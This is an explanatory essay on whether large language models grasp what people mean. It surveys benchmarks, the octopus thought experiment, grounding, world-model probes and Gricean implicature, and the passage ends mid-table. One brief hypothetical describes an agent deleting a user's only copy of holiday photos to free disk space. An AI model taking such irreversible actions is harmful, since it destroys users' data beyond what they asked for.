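# Do large language models understand what people mean? Literal reading, intention, context, foresight and perception

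## What the critics say is missing

A large language model is a neural network trained first to predict the next piece of a text and then to follow instructions. These models power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Critics have long said that the models handle words well without grasping what people mean by them.

Suppose a woman pastes three property listings into a chatbot and writes, "I need a flat for my mother, who can't manage stairs any more. Which of these has the best view?" The chatbot recommends the fourth-floor flat, which overlooks a park, even though the listing says the building has no lift. The answer is correct about the view but useless to her, because her mother couldn't get up to the flat.

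People who complain about answers like this usually have one of five things in mind:

- Models read too literally: they respond to what a sentence says by its words and grammar alone. Someone asks "Is there any way to make this email shorter?" and the model replies that yes, there are several ways, and leaves the email as it was.
- Models misjudge intentions: they get wrong what a person wants or is trying to do. A novelist asks how fast a certain poison works, and the model treats her as a poisoner.
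- Models lose context: they forget or mix up what came earlier. A man mentions at the start of a long conversation that he is vegetarian, and twenty messages later his meal plan has chicken in it.
- Models lack foresight: they do not work out what will follow from an action before taking it. A user wants more space on his laptop, and the model deletes the folder with the only copy of his holiday photos.
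- Models perceive poorly: they get wrong what is in front of them. A photo shows six cups and the model counts five.

The bad advice about the flat could have come from any of these. Perhaps the model answered only the literal question about the view, or treated the woman as curious when she was choosing a flat. If she had mentioned her mother forty messages earlier, the model may have lost track of it. It may have had every fact it needed but failed to work out what would happen when the mother came home with her shopping. Or the words "no lift" may have appeared only in a photo of the listing, which the model misread. Each failure would give the woman the same bad answer but need a different repair. Letting a model take in more text at once, for example, would not help it read the photo.

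Test results also show that a model can follow a long argument and still miscount the mugs on a table. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people find easy, some in text and some with pictures. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but that share partly reflects how many of the prompts had pictures, so it doesn't measure how bad models are at seeing in general. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

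Models can also make the opposite mistake and read too much into a request, which is easy to overlook when the complaint is about literal reading. For example, a model asked to correct one spelling mistake might rewrite the paragraph.

### How a model learns to answer

Training starts with a huge collection of text, often trillions of tokens. A token is the unit that a model processes, which can be a word, a piece of a word or an encoded piece of an image. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model takes in a series of tokens and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives an example in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). After "The professor gave the student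 a lower grade than he", the word "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in the network, to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. GPT-3, a model from 2020, had about 175 billion parameters.

The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, gives the formula. Training looks for the parameters Θ that make this sum as large as possible:

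Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, and k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use. The formula has no term for a speaker or for what a speaker wants. At this stage, a model learns about people only what helps it predict the text, which may be quite a lot, since people wrote it.

This stage, pretraining, produces a model that can continue a text but is not yet very useful as an assistant. Developers next train it on instructions paired with good responses. They usually then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In one version, which relies on human feedback, people compare several replies and choose the best, and a second model learns to predict their choices and supplies the scores. A rater usually has only the reply to go on, so one who skimmed the listing might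 rate the fourth-floor flat quite highly.

In mathematics and programming, developers can do without the rater because a computer can check the answer. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a checking program that gives the model +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one. This method has driven much of the recent progress in both fields, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. It is harder to use where success is vague or only becomes clear later, since no program can check, for example, whether the mother will be happy in the flat.

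The research also constantly discusses two other kinds of system, reasoning models and agents. A reasoning model has been trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which helps most visibly with logic and mathematics. An agent uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal that someone gave it. It consists of a model and a "harness", ordinary code that repeatedly calls the model, runs the tools it selects and feeds the results back. A misread request can do more harm with an agent than with a chatbot, because the agent may act on the mistake, for example by deleting photos, before the user can object.

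### Right, reliable, or understanding?

Arguments about whether language models understand people go wrong because they treat three separate questions as one: whether the model gives the right answer, whether it still does so when the wording changes, and whether it understands in the philosophical sense.

Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, check only whether a model's answers are right. The model usually gets each question once, and its score is the percentage it answers correctly.

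Reliability needs a different test, because a model can answer one version of a question and fail another that people would call the same. Mitchell describes a study in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". Their size doesn't affect the count, so the total is still 190. All the models they tested did substantially worse on problems with such details than on the originals. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, which is old for this field.

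Kelly and colleagues grouped their exam's prompts into 136 families of four. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family has one original question and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try, and they could get at least one question right in every family. But on average they got all four right in only 85.8% of families. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

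So these models nearly always have the ability but do not always use it. For someone who wants to hand over a job and stop checking, the lower number is the one that matters. It is not the failure rate on easy questions in general, because the researchers chose questions that catch models out. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models had made a mistake on it in four attempts, and they also wanted failures that would look absurd.

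Reliability does not prove understanding. A pocket calculator does sums reliably, but hardly anyone thinks it understands arithmetic. Nor does a failure prove that an ability is missing. Van Duijn and colleagues borrow a distinction from cognitive science between competence, which is the underlying ability, and performance, which is how well someone does on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she did not follow the question. Philosophers also disagree about whether a system trained on text could understand it at all, and benchmark scores will not settle that disagreement.

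### Three checks on a test result

To judge any result, a reader needs to know which model the researchers tested, and when. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a measure called the 50% time horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines it as the time people need for the software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The second figure is rough (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), but a claim about "AI" from the previous winter was probably out of date by March. Models of the same age also differ. In the exam with the mugs, success on whole families ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% among twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. People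 who post a silly answer online often don't say which model produced it.

Researchers often call a task "easy for humans" on impression alone, without measuring how people score on the same items. Kelly and colleagues aimed for tasks that a majority of people can complete, so a fair number may be unable to. Van Duijn and colleagues also point out that human participants may get instructions, practice rounds and attention checks, while the model gets only the question. This makes models look worse than they are. Tests made for people can instead inflate a model's apparent ability because, as Mitchell notes of the bar exam, they rest on the assumption that the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet.

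Her point leads to the last check, for whether the items, or close copies of them, could have been in the training data, a problem researchers call contamination. OpenAI's GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on problems published afterwards. Mitchell takes that as a strong sign that its training data included the earlier ones. Writing new questions and keeping them private both help. The exam with the mugs uses newly written prompts, and its makers have published only about a fifth of them. The problem is worst for famous puzzles. Once a trick question has spread on social media, only a new variant of it is informative.

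### The contrast in December 2026

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with the company's model Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI has also advanced quickly in software. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting that models such as GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

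In the same month, the best models still made mistakes about coffee mugs. They also did less well on work that required judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new evaluations for its own researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful. Epoch AI, a research group, tried six leading models on real tasks from its own office. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

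Mitchell gives the critics' interpretation of this pattern, which is usually called "jagged intelligence". In people, she argues, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, so an examiner can infer a lot from a few questions. That inference fails with models. She thinks the unevenness arguably comes from limits built into systems that learn by imitating language. Unlike models, people go looking for information, have bodies and care about what their actions lead to. She accepts that text holds an enormous amount of information about the physical and social world, but concludes that if models have inner pictures of that world, the pictures are unlike ours. She also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who is otherwise far more optimistic about what prediction can teach, as saying that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people."

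The November results support her point about unevenness, but they are less clear on whether the unevenness is still as large. Each question chosen for the exam in May and June was one that at least one model on the selection panel got wrong. By November, the leading models were answering nearly all of them correctly on the first try. The models may have improved within half a year, or many of the questions may have been ones that only the weakest model on the panel got wrong.

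Her explanation is harder to test. One would expect an uneven record if imitating language leaves something out, but also if developers train hardest on tasks where a program can mark the answers. In the second case, the gaps should shrink wherever somebody finds a way to mark the other tasks automatically.

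## Can a system trained on text understand it?

Understanding a word can mean at least three things. Take "lift", from the property listing. Someone who understands it can:

- use it correctly, as in "the lift is out of order";
- draw the right inferences from it, for example that a woman who can't manage stairs shouldn't move to the fourth floor of a building without one;
- connect it to the world, so that the word is about actual lifts and they could find one in a hallway.

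Few people still doubt that language models use words correctly. People disagree about how well models draw inferences, and about whether a system that learns from text could have what philosophers call grounding, the connection between words and the things they are about.

### Knowing a language and using it

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, distinguish two kinds of competence. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, including what words mean and how their meanings combine. It lets English speakers use "are" in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", even though the singular "bedroom" is next to the verb, and accept "a beautiful five days in New York", even though "a" doesn't usually go with a plural. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world, which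 draws on abilities that aren't specific to language. These are formal reasoning, knowledge of the world (about lifts and stairs, for example), keeping track of a situation and social reasoning.

Evidence that language is distinct from thought comes from studies of the brain. A network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or think about what somebody else believes. People with global aphasia have lost nearly all their language, yet some of them can still play chess and handle complicated social situations. If language and thought are separate in this way, we can't infer much about a model's ability to think from its fluency, or about its knowledge of English from its bad reasoning.

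Mahowald and colleagues judged that models were close to people in formal competence, at least in English, and patchy in functional competence. One model, trained on roughly as much language as a child might hear, scored 86% on a test of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, compared with 89% for people. But models that handled the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" could have trouble inferring from it that if the syntax improves, so do the semantics. The newest model they discussed was GPT-4, so their judgment of functional competence is out of date.

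Critics doubt that the brain evidence supports such a sharp distinction. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that two abilities may use different mechanisms in adults even if they developed together in childhood. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, point to a problem with applying the distinction to models. Someone with aphasia can show thought without words, for instance by composing music, but a text model gets every test in words, so researchers can't easily tell whether it failed at the thinking or the reading. The distinction is still useful for sorting mistakes, even if it doesn't match two separate parts of a model.

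### Did Mary deceive Lucy?

*Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models understand very simple sentences. Its 40 prompts use common verbs and contain no pronouns or negation. In one, the model reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and has to say whether Mary deceived Lucy. To answer correctly, it only has to recognize that "Lucy was deceived by Mary" and "Mary deceived Lucy" describe the same event.

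The researchers asked seven models each question six times, three times with no limit on length and three times with an instruction to answer in one word, for a total of 240 replies per model. They tested most of the models in December 2023. They also recruited 400 native English speakers, who each answered half of the questions three times.

As a group, the models did no better than chance. Google's Bard did worse than chance, Llama 2 and Falcon got 66% right, and GPT-4 got 83%. Their answers also changed when questions were repeated: Bard was consistent on only 66% of items, and Falcon, the most consistent model, on 83%. People were mostly right and seldom changed their answers, and 51 of the 400 made no mistakes. Given the statement that John "read to himself, Anthony and Franck", Google's Gemini replied that it couldn't tell whether Franck had been read to. Its reply requested more details,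 including what John was reading. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a real understanding of language.

Some of the expected answers are debatable. One prompt reads "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly" and asks whether Molly was kissed. The expected answer is no, but the researchers admit that some people think of a kiss as mutual. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) argued in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* that choices like this made people look better than they were and models worse. When they restricted rereading, people's accuracy fell to 73%, below Falcon's 76% and GPT-4's 81%. That comparison unfairly favors the models, which have the whole prompt available while they answer. They also found that o1-mini, a newer reasoning model from OpenAI, got every question right, which doesn't depend on that comparison.

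Language models still had trouble with harder sentences in 2025. In "The dog the cat chased barked", one clause sits inside another, and writers can keep nesting more clauses in the same way. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) reports tests on such sentences at increasing levels of complexity. On hard questions about plausible sentences at level six, Claude scored 18.0% without reasoning and 58.8% with it. People also struggle to follow deeply nested sentences, so the low scores alone don't show that models understand less than people do.

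The effect of plausibility is more worrying. At level three, models answering easy questions without reasoning were right 84.1% of the time for plausible sentences and 66.9% for implausible ones, which suggests that they relied partly on what usually happens and not only on the grammar. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in models given a second task. With the extra task, they more often denied the literal meaning of implausible sentences, such as one in which a cocktail blends a bartender.

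o1-mini's perfect score would probably not change Dentella and colleagues' minds. They hold that an ability to understand meaning can't emerge from statistical inference, however well a system does on tests. Julian Michael's essay *To Dissect an Octopus* recalls a similar reaction in 2015, when someone asked Leora Morgenstern what she would think if a statistical system passed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test she had helped propose that was designed to require common sense. She answered, "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was." She had a point, because systems later scored over 90% while still seeming to lack general understanding. But someone who responds to every success this way needs a reason that doesn't come from test scores.

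### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, offer such a reason. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.) Their argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form, such as marks on a page, and something outside language.
2. A system trained only to predict text sees only form.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to learn the relation.

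So, they conclude, such a system cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller write meaning as a relation, M ⊆ E × I. It is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a speaker can use e to get across. To understand is to work out i from e. A listener starts from the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same in every context, and adds what they know about the situation and the speaker. If a photographer says "do a Napoleon", for example, the listener has to work out that this means putting a hand inside their coat. Bender and Koller think text alone can't teach a system conventional meanings either, because those also connect language to things outside it.

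Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

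The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks, and she asks how to turn them into a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus can't help her this time.

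Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a model from 2019, which suggested among other things that A should punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly in five attempts. They said the sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. *To Dissect an Octopus* reports that GPT-3 soon got such sums right and, with careful prompting, gave reasonable advice about the bear. Bender replied that the story was there to show what is missing from a model's input. That is a fair account of a thought experiment, but it makes the conclusion hard to test, because if the claim is only that some question will eventually expose the octopus, no correct answer counts against it.

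### Is form really all there is?

The premise that models learn only from form no longer fits the models people use. Bender and Koller applied this premise only to systems trained purely to predict text, and they accepted that a system could learn meaning from other data to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend. Today's models also learn from people's ratings and from programs that check the models' answers, and many take in images.

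Bender and Koller imagined a model that had read all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but had never seen a program run. They thought it obviously couldn't work out what a program would do. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub is full of tests, lines that state what a function should return for a given input. To predict the next token in `assertEquals(f(x), …)`, a model in effect has to run the function f on x. Bender and Koller agreed that a system could learn from these lines, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise them. *To Dissect an Octopus* answers that the system might only need to notice a common pattern. Developers now train models on whether their code works, so the original argument no longer describes how models learn programming languages.

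Whether anyone can learn the relation from form alone is a harder question. *To Dissect an Octopus* extends the story to colours. Suppose the octopus has learned from the messages where every colour word lies between "light" and "dark", between "warm" and "cool", and so on, without knowing what any of these words refer to. It comes ashore, and A shows it examples of light, dark and the other extremes. It can then identify lavender, although nobody has shown it that colour. According to the essay, it learned the word partly underwater and partly on land. Bender accepted that a small "toe hold" combined with the structure of language could in principle teach a learner a great deal.

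Real models provide some evidence for this. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, cite work in which a model trained on text recovered much of how colours relate to one another. Given a few examples linking words to real colours, models could match the two. This leaves Bender and Koller with the narrower claim that a learner needs some contact with the world, but perhaps not much.

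They also point out that children don't learn a language just by hearing it. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television, for instance, didn't learn German. But television has pictures as well as words, so those children had more than form to learn from. The example is better evidence that children need other people to talk to.

### Meaning without pointing

Piantadosi and Hill reject the premise that meaning must be a relation to something outside language. They hold that a word gets its meaning from how its concept connects with others, a view called conceptual role theory. People understand "justice", which nobody can point to, and "aphid-sized accordion", although none exists. The look of a postage stamp also seems inessential to the idea. If a country made its stamps of glass, or too small to see, people would still call them stamps because they pay for a letter's delivery.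 On this view, a model that has learned how the concept of a stamp connects with payment, letters and delivery has learned part of the word's meaning.

Text could teach a model these connections because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They don't say that models understand everything people do. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, which is a real gap, but they treat it as only one of the many parts of a concept.

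Bender and Koller had already considered something like this. They cite the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who argued that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, since every definition leads only to more Chinese words. They argue that if language is for telling other people things about the world, connections among words leave out its main function. This objection is strong for a word like "coconut" but much weaker for one like "justice", so each side may be right about different words.

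Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that even "coconut" may be less of a problem than it looks. If some ants happened to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, the pattern wouldn't be about anyone. But suppose Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. He has read only one line about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credited him with Gödel's proof. Luke has still said something false about Peano, so his word must refer to Peano. It does so because he picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano himself.

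Many people who can't tell an elm from a beech still mean elms when they say "elm", partly because they rely on experts to know the difference. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model's words might refer in the same way, since the text it learned from also has a history. They leave open whether a model belongs to the community that uses the words, partly because a speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use a word as others do. Ants don't have that intention, and it is unclear whether models do.

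Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that the model knows much about coconuts. Luke's message is about Peano, though Luke knows almost nothing about him. Bender and Koller were asking whether a system could learn how words relate to the world, which is a different question from whether its words refer. So grounding covers two separate things, a word's reference to elms and its user's ability to find one in a wood, and the word's history can provide only the first.

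### The board inside the network

Another reply comes from looking inside networks. Keller and Eisenmann argue that a simple goal can require complicated means. They therefore see a misunderstanding of optimisation in the common criticism that a system trained to predict the next word can't be doing anything more than that.

The best-known example uses Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip each other's. As van Duijn and colleagues describe it, researchers trained a small network only to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. They never gave it a board or the rules. They then trained probes, small programs for reading a particular fact from a network's internal activity, and recovered the position of every disc. When they changed the network's internal representation of the position, it predicted moves that were legal on the changed board. So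 the network was using that representation to predict moves.

The probes in that study were fairly complex, so a sceptic could suspect that the probes, rather than the network, had computed the state of the board. Other researchers later showed that a much simpler probe worked if it looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The network evidently represented the board from the point of view of the player about to move.

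The network had what researchers call a world model, an internal representation of how a situation works that lets a system predict what comes next. But other networks had much worse ones. Models trained on taxi rides in Manhattan predicted the next turn almost perfectly but did badly when researchers added unusual detours. The street map implied by their predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers. Models trained on planetary orbits predicted the paths well without finding a law, like Newton's, that worked for new problems.

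Van Duijn and colleagues explain the difference partly by the training data. An Othello model trained on random games passed tests of coherence, while one trained on championship games failed them. Random play reaches many positions that good players avoid. Text is more like championship play or sensible taxi routes, because people write about what they find worth mentioning. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that models trained on text probably end up with a collection of partly inconsistent sketches.

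Othello is also an unusually favourable case, because a list of moves determines where every disc is, while a description of a coconut doesn't determine everything about the coconut. The experiments show that a network can find structure that isn't explicit in its training data, but not that it knows what the structure is about, since nothing in a list of moves connects the moves to a physical board.

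### Understanding as a useful assumption

Van Dijk and colleagues question what people mean when they say a model doesn't "really" understand. Critics often appeal to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules in books. His answers look competent to people outside the room, but he understands none of them. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that if a Chinese speaker took his place, nobody outside could tell.

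Nobody can directly observe another person's understanding either. Someone who sees a man running towards a bus stop assumes he wants to catch the bus and expects him to wave at the driver. People attribute beliefs and desires to others because it helps to predict what they will do, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called taking the intentional stance. Van Dijk and colleagues think it can be reasonable to treat a model this way for the same reason. They add that scientists could decide against it if they want more than useful predictions, such as a fit with what is known about brains.

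Critics answer that people attribute understanding far too easily. In the 1960s, users grew attached to ELIZA, a chatbot that followed simple rules, and A was happy with the octopus's reply about her catapult. The pragmatist can accept these examples, because assuming that a system understands is only worthwhile if the assumption predicts well, and A's would have failed as soon as she met the bear. With current models, the assumption predicts well in some areas and badly in others, as the coffee mug example showed.

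### What the proofs show

Bender and Koller doubted in 2020 that a pure language model could add three and five. Six years later, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. This doesn't refute their argument, because Claude's training goes well beyond predicting text. But it is very strong evidence that a model can help draw correct inferences, since nobody had written a proof that Claude could have repeated from its training data.

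Understanding mathematics may also consist mostly of drawing the right inferences. Nobody can point to a prime number, and mathematicians learn what one is largely by learning what follows from the definition. If Piantadosi and Hill are right about meaning, a system that finds new and correct consequences of mathematical definitions understands much of what those definitions mean.

Searle's man could check the whole proof with a rulebook, because Lean, the language of the proof, checks symbols purely by their form. Finding a proof is much harder. Nobody would reach 17 million correct lines by trying symbols at random, so the system must have had some way of telling which steps were worth taking. We can't tell from the proof whether that was a general grasp of the mathematics or a very large number of narrow tricks. Van Duijn and colleagues describe research that found such tricks in models'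 arithmetic, where many separate parts each handled a narrow pattern of numbers.

The proof is also little evidence that a model can connect words to physical things. Formal reasoning is only one of the four abilities that Mahowald and colleagues include in functional competence, and a proof doesn't require anyone to recognise a lift or know what a woman wants for her mother. Even in mathematics, a proof checker can't check whether the statement it receives is the one mathematicians had in mind, so people have to judge that.

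## Literal and intended meaning in conversation

Most conversation isn't meant to be taken as literally as a mathematical statement. If Esther invites Juan to a party and he answers "I have to work", he has turned her down without saying no. Esther has to get from the literal meaning of his sentence to its intended meaning, which is what he wants her to understand. Linguists call this step pragmatic inference. Critics who say models read too literally mean that models often fail to make this inference.

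### How a hearer works it out

Most research on this starts from an account by the philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*. He thought that people in a conversation are usually cooperating, at least to some degree, and that hearers count on this. His cooperative principle asks speakers to contribute whatever the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Under it he put four groups of more specific rules, or maxims, and compared each with the help people expect on a practical job:

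- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. A man mending a car who needs four screws expects his helper to hand him four.
- Quality: don't say what you believe is false or have no good evidence for. A cook who needs sugar doesn't expect salt.
- Relation: be relevant. The same cook, busy mixing ingredients, doesn't expect a good book.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly. A helper should make it obvious what he is doing and get on with it.

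Grice called what a speaker conveys without saying it an implicature. In one of his examples, a driver standing by a car that won't move tells a passer-by, "I am out of petrol." The passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The driver can reason like this:

1. He has said only that there is a garage nearby. He hasn't said that it is open or that it has petrol.
2. I have no reason to think he isn't trying to help.
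3. If he thought the garage was shut or had no petrol, his remark would be irrelevant.
4. So he must think that it is open and has petrol, or at least that it may be.
5. He knows I can work this out, and he has done nothing to stop me.
6. So that is what he wants me to understand.

People rarely go through these steps consciously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of someone who hears "Could you close the door?" and just closes it. But Grice held that a hearer must be able to justify a conversational implicature with an argument of this kind, even if she grasped it at once.

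Speakers can also break a maxim openly to imply something. A teacher writing a reference for a pupil who wants a job in philosophy says only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he came to tutorials regularly. The teacher obviously knows more. The reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy and that the teacher would rather not write it down.

A speaker can cancel an implicature, but not the literal meaning of what he said. The passer-by could say, "There is a garage round the corner, but it shuts at six," and the driver would drop the inference without thinking the passer-by had contradicted himself. The situation can also cancel an implicature, if it shows that the speaker isn't following the usual rules. So a good hearer has to draw these inferences and know when to give them up.

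Grice noticed that several explanations may fit the same remark, so it can be unclear exactly what a speaker has implied, but researchers who write a multiple-choice test for models must still choose one correct answer. Speakers also leave some things unsaid because they are too obvious, such as the need to take the car to a car wash, and this too affects how researchers test models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that later theorists have changed Grice's maxims or, in relevance theory, replaced them with a different principle, but experiments on language models mostly use his original ideas.

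### The early tests

In 2022, a version of GPT-3 answered the question "Have you seen my phone?" with "Yes, I have seen your phone." *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) uses that reply to introduce a test of 600 short exchanges, including the one between Esther and Juan. Each exchange came in two versions, one ending "which means no" and the other "which means yes". A model was correct if it gave a higher probability to the version that made sense, so guessing would score 50%.

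Models with only pretraining scored around 60%, while people averaged 86.2%. Models also trained on varied instructions did better, with GPT-4 reaching 81.8%. Given five worked examples and a chance to reason first, GPT-4 scored 86.5%, about the same as the average person. Reasoning helped, for example, on an item in which someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told "You can't rely on it," which implies that there is one. GPT-4 got this item wrong under all six wordings of the prompt when it answered directly, but right under five of them when it reasoned first.

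Replying in a conversation is harder than choosing between yes and no. In *Is the Pope Catholic?*, Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024) had five open models reply to irony, metaphor, indirect requests and remarks that break Grice's maxims. In one case, Annie asks Kelly how many books she plans to read over the summer, and Kelly says a million. GPT-4 judged whether each reply was closer to a sample reply to the intended meaning or to one that took the remark literally. On average, the models' replies were closer to the first only 50 to 55% of the time, which is about chance. The models did worst with broken maxims, as when someone remarks on the pleasant weather to avoid talking about a bad date.

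The best of the five models still scored only 75% when the researchers told it what the speaker meant and which figure of speech she was using, so it had trouble using the intention as well as working it out. But the scoring was rather strict. One reply counted as literal was "That's quite an ambitious reading list," which a friend might well say to Kelly as a joke. All five models were also small or old by today's standards, and the study left out the leading commercial ones.

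### What newer models still get wrong

Some models now interpret replies like Juan's almost as well as people do. *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (Eo and Lim, 2026) included some of these replies as a comparison. In one example, a person asks for help with moving house and the other says, "Oh, my legs hurt." OpenAI's o3 and a Llama model with only three billion parameters both chose the right interpretation 96% of the time, compared with 99% for people.

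Models have more trouble with messier conversation. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition*, tested whether models notice an implicature and also notice when the speaker withdraws it. Bo asks Aya if there is anything to help with, and Aya says she thinks Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. This suggests that Bo could buy them. If Aya adds that Cai must have got round to it by now, Bo should be less sure. In the researchers' notation, a model passes if

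P(b | c, u) > P(¬b | c, u) and P(b | c, u, u×) < P(b | c, u),

where b is the implied belief, c the context, u the remark and u× the one that cancels it. In other words, the model has to find the implied belief more likely than not after the first remark, and less likely after the second than it was before.

The strongest models, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people at recognising that "some" usually implies "not all", and at spotting unstated causal links between sentences in newspaper articles. On 50 exchanges from real conversations, models had trouble beating chance, but some of the inferences drawn from those exchanges are weak. For example, one speaker says "We're close to the golf course," and the implied belief is that they play golf near their home, although many people who live near a golf course never play.

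When the same researchers took away the context or the remark itself, models still gave the expected answer in many cases, which is a reason to distrust their successes too. For instance, a model can guess that not all places charge a certain tax because that is usually true, without understanding how the speaker used "some".

Some of the remaining mistakes come from reading too much into a question rather than taking it literally. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) kept a question the same and changed the situation around it. For example, "Don't you feel cold?" is a request to close the window if a timid guest says it to a host sitting in a draught. On 400 hard items, twelve models scored between 45% and 67%, while people averaged 88%. The models often read too much into the question. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with the groceries, "Do you need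 me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a kind offer, but one model took it to mean "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

The researchers chose many of the hard items because models and people disagreed about them, so the gap of 21 points or more overstates the difference on ordinary questions. But the examples are evidence against the view that models read only the literal meaning, since a model that interprets an offer of help as an insult has inferred a meaning well beyond the words.

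### The lawn and the pizza

The most detailed recent case for a literal bias is about the word "if". Consider two sentences:

- "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you 50$."
- "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven."

Most people take the offer about the lawn to mean that there will be no money unless somebody mows it, but nobody takes the sentence about pizza to mean that there is no pizza if the hearer has already eaten. Philosophers call the second kind of sentence a "biscuit conditional", after J. L. Austin's example about biscuits on a sideboard.

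Classical logic treats both sentences as "if p, then q", which is false only when p is true and q is false. In the lawn sentence, p is "you mow the lawn" and q is "you get the money". In the pizza sentence, p is "you're hungry" and q is "there's pizza in the oven". The table compares this logical reading with what people usually understand.

| p | q | Logic: if p, then q | Usual reading of the lawn sentence: q if and only if p | Usual reading of the pizza sentence: q in any case |
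|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | false |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | true | false |

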